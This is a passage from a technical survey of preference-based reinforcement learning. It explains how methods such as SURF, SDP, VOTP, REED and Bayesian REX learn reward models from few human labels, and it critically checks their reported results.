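Pseudo-labels can also reinforce the reward model's errors, because the model trains on labels derived from its own predictions. Researchers call this confirmation bias. In the earlier hopping robot example, the early clips never separated distance from height, so the reward model might have learned to reward only height, with weights (0, 1). Suppose the buffer contains an unlabelled pair in which one robot is ahead by 5 units of distance and the other by 5 units of height. The model predicts a 0.993 probability that the higher robot is preferred, so the program accepts the pseudo-label. The update then raises the weight on height and lowers the weight on distance. A teacher who cared about distance would have chosen the other robot, but the program does not query the teacher about this pair.

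SURF limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels in several ways. Its confidence threshold removes the most doubtful ones, and on Walker-walk only the lowest of the four thresholds tested, 0.95, clearly hurt performance. SURF also recomputes the pseudo-labels at every training step, so they can flip when new human labels change the reward model. Every batch includes human labels, and each accepted pseudo-labeled pair changes the reward model only slightly. But a probability of 0.993 reflects only the difference between two segments' total predicted rewards, and a reward model that has learned the wrong feature can easily produce it.

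*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this kind of overconfidence by training on labels of (0.95, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). With these labels, the best fit to an answer is a difference of about 2.9 between the sums instead of an infinite one.

### Starting from behaviour that is known to be bad

Labels can also come from outside the reward model. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an agent acting at random nearly always does badly. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labels every step with the lowest reward the environment can give, $r_{\min}$, which is 0 in the locomotion tasks. Before anyone answers a question, the reward model trains to minimise

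$$\big(\hat r(s,a) - r_{\min}\big)^2$$

on these steps. They also go into the replay buffer, where the agent trains on them briefly and collects some new behaviour. The teacher's questions are about the new behaviour only, and from then on PbRL proceeds as usual. The artificial rewards don't last, since each new reward model rescores the buffer.

A network could satisfy this objective by outputting 0 for every input, without learning anything useful. Muslimani and Taylor tested two ways of getting a similar output without real data. Setting all the network's weights to zero worked much worse, but zero weights are known to hamper later training. Pretraining on random numbers instead of real states and actions also worked worse, which is better evidence that the reward model learns something about what bad behaviour looks like.

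They added SDP to four PbRL algorithms, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and did not significantly harm either in the other 13. At least one of the 23 improvements is doubtful, because with RUNE on Door-unlock, success rose from 26% to 36% with margins of error of 23 and 39 points. The final scores below are average returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the others.

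| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 83 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 202 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 643 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 551 | 753 |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 14% | 54% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 20% | 80% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 70% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 0% | 66% |

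PEBBLE and SURF also received the 50,000 random steps, so SDP didn't outperform them by having more data. Its advantage may come partly from better queries, because SDP excludes the random steps from its queries, while the other methods could apparently use labels on them.

The table also includes an independent test of SURF, with much weaker results than in the original experiments. SURF scored higher than PEBBLE on five tasks and lower on four, mostly with wide, overlapping error margins. Muslimani and Taylor used a different reward network and a threshold of 0.99 throughout, whereas Park and colleagues used 0.999 on Window Open, so the settings may explain some of the difference. If so, SURF needs more tuning than the original ablations suggest, and tuning is awkward when the true reward is unknown.

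SDP depends on someone knowing that the data are bad. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor gave it steps from a fully trained agent on Cheetah-run, but it worked with data from partly trained agents doing a related task, such as a walker learning to stand. In effect, a person makes one judgement about a whole collection of behaviour instead of many comparisons.

Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP with 16 people who had not worked on the method. Twelve of them had a background in AI. Seven people trained agents to swing up and balance a pendulum with 40 answers, and 12 trained agents to do the same with a pole on a cart with 48 answers (three people did both). Each person trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE. SDP did significantly better in both tasks, in learning speed or final performance. Too few studies run such tests. Of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and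 Taylor surveyed, fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the researchers.

### Spreading ten labels through a video model

A more recent method, VOTP, infers labels by comparing how clips look (Luu, Kim and colleagues, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It works offline, so the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour that it can't add to. The teacher labels ten pairs of clips, and VOTP infers labels for 10,000 other pairs in locomotion or 50,000 in manipulation.

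VOTP turns every segment into a video clip and feeds it to S3D, a network pretrained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities. S3D converts each clip to an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for clips that show similar things. VOTP then uses optimal transport to match an unlabelled pair, $u$ and $v$, to the 20 labelled segments.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Here each labelled segment holds an equal share of the material, $u$ and $v$ must each receive half of the total, and the cost of moving a unit is the distance between the two embeddings. The solution is a table $T$, in which $T_{gu}$ is the amount that moves from labelled segment $g$ to $u$. With $n$ labelled pairs, each made up of a preferred segment $g$ and a rejected segment $b$, and no ties, the score is

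$$S = 4n \sum_{(g,b)} \big( T_{gu} T_{bv} - T_{gv} T_{bu} \big)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A positive score means that $u$ matches the preferred segments and $v$ the rejected ones, so VOTP labels $u$ as better, and a negative score means the reverse. VOTP drops pairs with scores near zero, using a cutoff of 0.15 or 0.2 in locomotion and between 0.35 and 0.45 in manipulation.

Suppose there is one labelled pair. Clips $u$ and $v$ are at distances 1 and 2 from the preferred segment, and both are at distance 5 from the rejected one. Both are closest to the preferred segment, so looking up the nearest labelled segment doesn't show which clip is better. Optimal transport, however, can't match both clips fully to the preferred segment. Matching $u$ to the preferred segment and $v$ to the rejected one gives a weighted distance of $0.5 \times (1 + 5) = 3$, and the opposite matching gives 3.5,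 so the matching with the smaller distance favours $u$. In practice VOTP uses a faster, smoothed version of optimal transport that splits the weight less sharply. If the two pairings in the first matching get a weight of 0.4 each and the two in the opposite matching get 0.1 each, the score is $4 \times (0.16 - 0.01) = 0.6$, and VOTP labels $u$ as better.

A new reward model, which takes states rather than video as input, trains on both the human labels and the inferred ones. It rescores the recorded behaviour, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rescored data. The reward model isn't used to infer the labels, so its errors can't reinforce themselves as they can in SURF. Errors in the embeddings could still mislabel many similar pairs in the same way.

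### How much the inferred labels help

Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four locomotion datasets and four Meta-World tasks, with five runs of each method. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience of a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" ones mix expert behaviour with that of a partly trained agent. Every learned reward in this table uses ten labels. People provided the labels for the first dataset, and scripted teachers provided the rest.

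| Dataset | Reward of 0 everywhere | Labels only | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 52.1 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 106.3 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.7 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| Door-open | 59.6 | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
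| Drawer-open | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Plate-slide | 38.4 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Sweep-into | 46.6 | 36.0 | 40.8 | 64.0 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

The baseline is the column for a reward of 0 everywhere. An offline algorithm with no useful reward mostly copies the recorded behaviour, which is already good on some datasets. The zero reward reaches 100.7 on the expert walker dataset, so the other scores there are little evidence of the reward's quality. On all four Meta-World tasks, a reward model trained on ten labels alone did worse than the zero reward. VOTP beat the zero reward on every dataset and came close to the true reward on most.

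SURF did better than training on the labels alone on one walker dataset and all four Meta-World tasks, but much worse on both hopper datasets. Luu and colleagues attribute the poor hopper results to confirmation bias, which is plausible with only ten labels to start from, although they didn't measure how many of SURF's pseudo-labels were wrong.

Between 90% and 99% of VOTP's inferred labels agreed with the true reward on six of the seven datasets checked. On Sweep-into only 67% did, yet the success rate was 57.6%, close to the 59.0% that the same procedure reached with correct labels for all the pairs. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to label quality on that task.

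A small trial also tested VOTP on a real robot arm. With five human labels, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts when trained with VOTP, compared with five when trained on the labels alone. With ten labels, it opened a drawer seven times with VOTP, compared with five using only the labels.

### Whether the gain comes from transport or from the embeddings

VOTP uses a video network trained on a huge amount of human activity, which SURF lacks, so its advantage might owe little to optimal transport. To test this, Luu and colleagues kept the same labelled and unlabelled clips and replaced the transport step with three simpler rules. One gave each unlabelled pair the label of the most similar labelled pair, another compared its clips with the average preferred and average rejected clips, and the third took a vote among the labelled pairs, weighted by similarity. All three did clearly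 worse than transport, and comparing with averages did worst. So transport helps when the embeddings are already good.

The evidence on the embeddings is less complete. Networks trained on video generally did better than networks trained on still images, especially on the walker and on Door-open, which suggests that information about movement matters. But Luu and colleagues didn't try transport with an untrained network, or with distances between the simulator's raw states, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on pretraining. We also don't know whether the embeddings help because they resemble human judgements of similarity or just because they separate different movements.

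LiRE, another method in the table, uses neither a video network nor unlabelled pairs. It arranges the segments in a ranked list, so that if A beats B and B beats C, the reward model also learns that A beats C. With the same number of labels, LiRE matched or slightly beat VOTP on five of the eight datasets and came within about a point on a sixth. VOTP was clearly ahead only on the hopper's medium-replay data and on Plate-slide. So on most of these tasks, a method could get nearly enough information to train a good policy from ten labels, without a video model.

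## Teaching the reward model to predict what happens next

Augmentation and inferred labels give the reward model more pairs to train on, but each pair shows only which of two total rewards should be higher. The replay buffer also records what every action led to, and the third view is that the reward model should learn from that record. Metcalf and colleagues observe that people find it hard to rate a single action in a single state. They infer that people probably judge behaviour by its outcomes, so a reward model should encode the outcomes of actions.

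A standard reward model scores each state and action separately, so little in its training leads it to give similar features to actions with the same outcome. Suppose the hopping robot can land upright either by bending its knee early or by swinging its hip late. These are different motor commands, so an answer that raises the score of one may not change the score of the other. If the network has already learned that both lead to the same landing, it can give them similar features, and one answer then affects both scores.

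Metcalf and colleagues call their method Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics, or REED. The dynamics are the rules by which a state and an action produce the next state.

### From a state and an action to a prediction

REED's network has five parts:

1. A state encoder, $f_s$, turns the state into an embedding, which has 20 numbers for the walker and 78 for the quadruped.
2. An action encoder, $f_a$, does the same for the action, with 10 and 12 numbers.
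3. A fusion network, $f_{sa}$, joins the two embeddings and passes them through three layers of 256 units. Its output, $z^{sa}$, represents the state and action together.
4. A linear layer predicts the embedding of the next state from $z^{sa}$.
5. Another linear layer computes the reward from the same $z^{sa}$.

The prediction task and the preference task share the first three parts. Metcalf and colleagues deliberately use a linear predictor, which can succeed only if $z^{sa}$ already contains most of the information needed for the prediction. A deep predictor could compute the consequences of an action in its own layers, which the reward doesn't depend on.

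The prediction target is the embedding that $f_s$ computes for the next state in the buffer. PEBBLE's reward network can't supply this target because it mixes the state and the action from its first layer. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that the target must leave out the next action because the policy chooses it, and including it would make the reward model depend on the policy. Encoding states and actions separately avoids this and adds only about 0.007% to the walker network's parameters.

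The reward layer still has 256 inputs, so REED doesn't literally reduce $d$, the number of features in the inequality for linear rewards. If REED saves labels, it must be because the features are already arranged so that the reward layer can learn a lot from a few labels.

### Two ways to score a prediction

REED uses a linear layer to compress the predicted and actual embeddings into vectors $\hat y$ and $y$, which have five numbers each for the walker and ten each for the quadruped. It then compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

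Distillation REED takes its loss from SimSiam, a method for learning image features without labels:

$$\mathcal{L}^{SS} = -\cos\big(\hat y, \mathrm{sg}(y)\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ also passes through one extra linear layer. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes training treat $y$ as a constant, so an update can only improve the prediction. Otherwise, the network could also lower its loss by moving the target towards the prediction, and the easiest way to do that is to give all states the same embedding. The stop-gradient makes that outcome harder to reach but doesn't rule it out, because a network that gives all states the same embedding still gets the best possible loss, −1.

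Contrastive REED has to pick the true next state out of a batch of candidates $y_k$. Leaving aside some details of which pairs enter the sum, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{C} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y, \mathrm{sg}(y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\hat y, y_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.005, which magnifies small differences in similarity. If the prediction has a similarity of 0.95 to the true next state and 0.94 to a single wrong one, the fraction is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. A network could satisfy the distillation loss by giving all states the same embedding, but here it would score both candidates equally, for a loss of 0.69.

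### Alternating between prediction and preferences

REED can be added to PEBBLE or to Preference PPO. With PEBBLE, the agent first explores for 9,000 steps. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The network trains on the prediction task, using all the steps in the buffer. On the locomotion tasks it makes 20 passes over them.
2. A program copies the shared layers into the reward model.
3. The program picks the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees most, and the teacher compares them.
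4. The reward model trains on the answers, which can adjust the shared layers again.
5. PEBBLE then continues as usual until the next round.

The two losses therefore take turns. Prediction comes first so that the network already knows the newest behaviour when the program chooses the questions.

A budget of 50 labels means five questions in each of ten rounds, and the answers cover at most 1% of the walker's 500,000 training steps.

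### Results with a perfect teacher

Metcalf and colleagues ran each method ten times with the oracle teacher. They compared REED with PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, which also uses the policy's performance to update the reward model. The table gives the published normalised returns, averaged over training.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
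|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
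| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

REED's gains are largest on locomotion tasks with few labels. On Walker-walk with 50 labels, both versions of REED score about three times as high as PEBBLE and well above SURF, the next-best method. With 1,000 labels, PEBBLE reaches 0.85 on this task and REED 0.90, so prediction adds little. The advantage lasts longer on the quadruped, where REED still scores 1.3 with 2,000 labels, compared with 0.94 for PEBBLE.

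On the two manipulation tasks, contrastive REED scores highest in one of the four rows and SURF in the other three. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On Button Press with 2,500 labels, for example, the standard deviation is 0.25 for contrastive REED and 0.18 for PEBBLE.

REED also helps Preference PPO less than it helps PEBBLE. With 50 labels, it raises Preference PPO's score from 0.51 to 0.58 on the walker and lowers it slightly on the cheetah, but raises it from 0.68 to at least 0.90 on the quadruped. Metcalf and colleagues think that Preference PPO, which learns more slowly, collects less varied experience for training the prediction task. If so, REED depends partly on good exploration.

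### Checking the headline claims

According to the abstract, REED with 50 labels recovers 83% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward on Quadruped-walk, and 66% on Walker-walk. The abstract also claims that REED does as well with 50 labels as existing approaches do with 500 on the quadruped, the walker and the cheetah.

The 83% doesn't appear under REED in the main table. There, contrastive REED scores 0.31 on the quadruped, below PEBBLE, and the 0.83 belongs to Meta-Reward-Net. But the appendix of Metcalf and colleagues gives contrastive REED 0.83, with the same standard deviation of 0.12 that the main table prints for Meta-Reward-Net. The 2022 version, which didn't include Meta-Reward-Net, also gives contrastive REED 0.83. The two entries in the later table are very probably swapped. Correcting them would raise contrastive REED's mean from 0.64 to 0.69 and lower Meta-Reward-Net's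 from 0.57 to 0.52. (The appendix has no separate results for Meta-Reward-Net, so nothing there confirms that its true score was 0.31.)

Even so, 83% probably overstates REED's performance with 50 labels. Contrastive REED scores only 0.67 on the same task with 100 labels and 0.95 with 200, which suggests that luck contributed to its result at 50. Distillation REED improves steadily, from 0.65 with 50 labels to 0.78 with 100 and 0.90 with 200. The 83% in the abstract is also from Contrastive REED, whereas the 66% is from Distillation REED.

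The claim that 50 labels do the work of 500 holds on only one of the three tasks, even with PEBBLE as the sole comparison:

| Task | Better REED version, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 200 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped-walk | 0.83 (or 0.65) | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The figure in brackets is the score of distillation REED, which the possible swap doesn't affect. On the quadruped, REED does better with 50 labels than PEBBLE does with 500. REED needs about a quarter as many labels as PEBBLE on the cheetah, and between a tenth and a quarter as many on the walker. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net are harder to beat on the quadruped, where both score 1.10 with 500 labels. On the cheetah, though, REED with 50 labels scores higher than SURF and RUNE do with 500.

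### When the prediction task has a trivial answer

Distillation REED failed on both manipulation tasks because of representation collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly all states the same embedding and ignores the action. This leaves the reward model with almost no information for assigning different rewards.

When observations are similar, the network is likely to learn little about what actions do. For example, a robot arm's state might consist of the two coordinates of a fixed button, both equal to 10, and the height of the gripper. If an action raises the gripper from 1.0 to 1.2, the states before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. A network that copied the current state would have a nearly perfect loss, so it would gain almost nothing by learning what the action did, even though a teacher would be watching the gripper move. In the Meta-World buffers, the average similarity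 between states was 0.9, and Metcalf and colleagues report that the network ended up encoding states with a constant function.

The published mean of 0.47 for distillation REED includes each collapse as a score of zero. Over the six locomotion rows alone, its mean is 0.80, compared with 0.52 for PEBBLE.

Contrastive REED doesn't collapse, but it can learn a different shortcut. In Meta-World, the goal's position is part of the state and changes between episodes, so the network can often identify the true next state by matching the goal, without learning what the action did. In the 2022 version, Metcalf and colleagues attribute the small gains to this shortcut. It would also work with anything else that stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes, such as the colour of a box, so the contrastive loss may encourage features unrelated to dynamics.

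Too much training on the prediction task can also make the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. This happened on Sweep Into, where the network overfitted to the task, so Metcalf and colleagues trained on it only at every fifth update of the reward model.

Learning from images did not cause collapse, and the average similarity was 0.7. For manipulation from images, the network predicted five steps ahead instead of one, so that more would change in between. On Window Open with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.22 and the two versions of REED scored 0.49 and 0.48. On Button Press, REED with 5,000 labels matched PEBBLE with 20,000. No method did well on Sweep Into, where the best score from images was 0.12.

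### What causes the gains

Besides learning dynamics, REED differs from PEBBLE in having separate encoders for states and actions, and an extra training task that uses the whole buffer. Metcalf and colleagues tested whether either of these differences could explain REED's results instead.

To test the architecture, they gave PEBBLE the new network without the prediction task. They conclude that it performs about as well as the old network or slightly worse. The scores with the oracle teacher support this conclusion for locomotion but not for manipulation.

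| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with new network | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Walker-walk | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
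| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

On the walker and the quadruped, the new network alone makes little difference, but adding prediction makes a large one. On the manipulation tasks, the new network alone accounts for most or all of the gain. Including the 20,000-label runs, the new network alone scores higher than contrastive REED in six of eight comparisons, ties in one and scores lower in one. The individual differences are within the noise, but overall there is no sign that prediction helped on these tasks, and it may have done some harm. The locomotion tests also didn't go below 250 labels, so they don't directly check the effect of the architecture at 50 labels, where the paper makes its main claims. The architecture probably doesn't matter much there, since it made little difference at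 250.

For the second test, Metcalf and colleagues replaced prediction with a task in which the network learned to produce similar embeddings for an image and a copy altered at random, mostly by cropping. This task also uses the whole buffer but doesn't involve actions or the passage of time.

| Task, from images | Labels | PEBBLE | With altered images | Distillation REED | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
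| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Walker-walk | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah-run | 250 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On the walker with 50 labels, altered images made no difference (5.6% of the true-reward agent's performance, against 5.5% for PEBBLE), while REED at least tripled the score. This is good evidence that the choice of extra task matters. On the quadruped, however, altered images gave more than half of REED's gain with 50 labels and nearly all of it with 500. On the cheetah with 250 labels, altered images matched one version of REED and beat the other, although Metcalf and colleagues write that REED always did better than this control.

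The control also trains only the state encoder, whereas REED trains the action encoder and the fusion layers too. REED's advantage could therefore come from learning what actions lead to, or from giving the later layers any useful training. A closer control would train the same three parts to reconstruct the current state and action from $z^{sa}$, which requires no knowledge of what happens next. Metcalf and colleagues didn't try this, and they ran the altered-image control only with images, where PEBBLE barely learns to walk. Prediction clearly helps on locomotion, and it plausibly helps because it encodes dynamics, but that explanation is not yet proven.

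In a further experiment with few labels, REED's predicted reward for the same step changed less than PEBBLE's from one update of the reward model to the next, which gives the policy a steadier target. With 500 or more labels, there was little difference.

The other experiment froze each finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A reward that was useful only because it changed along with a particular policy should do badly in this test. Agents trained on REED's frozen rewards did better than those trained on PEBBLE's, so the rewards themselves had improved. On the quadruped with more than 200 labels, the new agent learned faster than one trained on the true reward. On the walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones, with or without REED, which suggests that both kinds of reward overfit somewhat to the behaviour they were trained on.

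### Measuring how far apart states are

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, use time in a different way. Their reward model doesn't predict the next state. Instead, the distance between two states in its last hidden layer should reflect how many actions the agent takes to get from one to the other. For two states at steps $i$ and $j$ of the same recent trajectory, with embeddings $e(s_i)$ and $e(s_j)$, the loss is

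$$\mathcal{L}^{a} = \Big(\lVert e(s_i) - e(s_j) \rVert^2 - (j - i)\Big)^2$$

Two states nine steps apart should therefore have embeddings at a distance of 3. States that look alike but take many steps to get between end up far apart, so the network doesn't need labels to learn to separate them. The method uses only recent trajectories because the number of steps depends on the current policy. Step count is also a rough measure of distance for walking, since a robot returns to almost the same pose with every stride, and two nearly identical states can count as a whole stride apart.

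Verma and colleagues add a second loss, for clips that no teacher has judged. It rests on the assumption that the teacher would like them. Take an unjudged clip $\tau$, and a labelled pair in which the teacher preferred $\tau_g$ to $\tau_b$. With $D$ as a distance between the lists of rewards that the model gives to the steps of two clips, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{t} = \max\big(0,\; D(\tau, \tau_g) - D(\tau, \tau_b) + m\big)$$

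averaged over the labelled pairs. It falls to zero once the rewards for $\tau$ are closer to those of the preferred clip than to those of the rejected one, by a margin $m$. The full objective adds the usual preference loss with a weight of 1, this loss with a weight of 0.5 and the distance loss with a weight of 3.

The assumption is odd because a replay buffer contains plenty of bad behaviour, especially from early in training. Muslimani and Taylor assume nearly the opposite about random behaviour, and their method works too. Perhaps this loss helps mainly by keeping the rewards for unjudged clips within a sensible range, although Verma and colleagues don't test that.

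Verma and colleagues report that, with 1,000 labels on Quadruped-walk, their method matched the return of an agent trained on the true reward (about 980), while PEBBLE reached about 400. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, their method succeeded almost every time. Each loss alone beat PEBBLE, and the two together did better still. These results are promising but limited, since they cover only two tasks and the figures for SURF come from the original SURF experiments instead of new runs. The paper also doesn't compare the distance loss with REED's prediction task, so it doesn't show which makes better use of the order of events.

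### Using dynamics outside the features

A model of what happens next can also help assign credit for the teacher's choice to individual steps of a clip. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) trains a transformer to predict the next state from everything earlier in the clip. The transformer gives each earlier step an attention weight, which indicates how much the prediction draws on that step. The method multiplies the clip's total predicted reward by these weights to get a target for each step, then adds a penalty for rewards that differ from the targets.

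If a five-step clip has a total reward of 1 and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, the target is 0.6 for the third step and 0.1 for each of the others. Verma and Metcalf report average gains in recovered reward of 20% on Meta-World and 15% on the DeepMind Control Suite. They also report success rates of at least 80% on Meta-World with as little as half the labels.

The method assumes that the steps a network needs for prediction are also the ones a person notices. That seems reasonable when a robot lines up a jump, but less so when it slightly scratches a table, which changes nothing afterwards. The targets also all have the same sign as the clip's total. If a robot walks well and then stumbles, the total may be positive and the stumble may get the most attention. The stumble would then get the largest positive target, and only the preference loss can correct this.

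More recent work gives the dynamics model a larger role. In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues train it together with the reward model and an estimate of long-term value, using the sum of their errors as the loss. The dynamics error is the squared difference between predicted and actual next states. But UBP2 also plans with these predictions, so its strong results on Meta-World don't show that prediction improves the reward model's features. *RENEW* (2026) instead uses preferences to correct the dynamics model. A person compares sequences generated by the model and can reject one in which the agent passes through a wall, regardless of its reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) learns which states a policy will visit over the long run, not just the next one, before using any preferences.

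## Learning features first and fitting preferences on top

REED alternates between training on prediction and training on preferences, so the preference labels keep changing the layers that compute the features. On the fourth view, those layers should be trained before the reward is fitted, and the labels should only have to set a few dozen parameters on top of them.

When the features are right, fitting preferences on top of them can take very few comparisons. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) generated 100 small grid worlds in which the reward was a weighted sum of four known features. They ranked random walks through each world by true reward, inferred the weights from the ranking, and computed the best policy for the inferred reward. With two walks (one comparison), this policy fell short of the best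 possible return by 1.78 on average. The shortfall was 0.42 with five walks (ten comparisons) and 0.02 with ten walks (45 comparisons).

Nobody has a list of the right features for an Atari game or a walking robot, so the features have to be learned too.

### Sixty-four features for an Atari game

Bayesian REX, the main method of Brown and colleagues, learns Atari games from 12 recordings of weak play. They ranked the recordings by game score, which they masked in the images, and the ranking gives 66 labelled pairs. A network compresses four stacked images into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. It trains on four self-supervised tasks, which call for different information:

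1. Inverse dynamics: infer the action from the features of two consecutive states. Following the agent's own movement is enough for this.
2. Forward dynamics: predict what comes next from the current features and the action. This also requires short-term changes in the surroundings.
3. Temporal distance: estimate how many steps separate two states of the same recording. This requires some measure of long-term progress.
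4. Autoencoding: reconstruct the images from the features, which favours keeping a bit of everything.

The network also trains on the preference loss, so its features depend partly on the labels. Brown and colleagues added the other tasks because they expected features trained on only 12 ranked recordings to overfit. Inverse dynamics, forward dynamics, temporal distance and the preference loss each use a single layer on top of $\phi(s)$, to encourage features that are useful in simple weighted sums.

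The features stay fixed after this training. The reward is $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, so only the 64 weights in $w$ are left to learn.

### Drawing 100,000 rewards in five minutes

Many different weights fit a ranking of 12 recordings well, so Bayesian REX doesn't settle on one set. It draws a large sample from the posterior, a probability distribution that favours weights under which the labels are likely. It does so with Markov chain Monte Carlo:

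1. Start from random weights $w$.
2. Change them slightly at random to get a proposal $w'$, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compute the Bradley-Terry probability of all 66 labels under $w$ and under $w'$.
4. Move to $w'$ if it makes the labels more likely. If it makes them less likely, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Record the current weights and go back to step 2.

Step 3 would be slow if every proposal meant running all 12 recordings through the network again. But with a linear reward, the total for a recording $\tau$ is

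$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau$$

The summed features $\Phi_\tau$ don't depend on $w$, so a program can compute them once and store them.

Suppose there are only two features, the summed features are (10, 4) for recording A and (7, 5) for recording B, and the label ranks A above B. Under weights of (0.6, 0.8), the totals are 9.2 and 8.2, and the label has a probability of 0.73. Under (0.8, 0.6), the totals are 10.4 and 8.6, and the probability is 0.86. A proposed move from the first weights to the second is always accepted, and the reverse move is accepted 85% of the time. All of this can be computed from the summed features without going back to the recordings.

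With 12 recordings and 64 features, computing each recording's total under a proposed reward takes 768 multiplications in all. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Earlier Bayesian methods had to find the best behaviour for every proposed reward, which in Atari means training an agent for more than ten hours per sample.

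The sampled rewards also give a measure of risk. Brown and colleagues compute a return that a policy should reach under 95% of them. In some games, this bound revealed agents that did nothing but still had a high average predicted return.

### Whether the self-supervised tasks helped

Brown and colleagues tested the features by training agents on the learned rewards and measuring the agents' true game scores. T-REX is an earlier method that fits a single reward network to the same ranking. The last three columns show results for Bayesian REX with features trained in different ways.

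| Game | Best recording | T-REX | Preference loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

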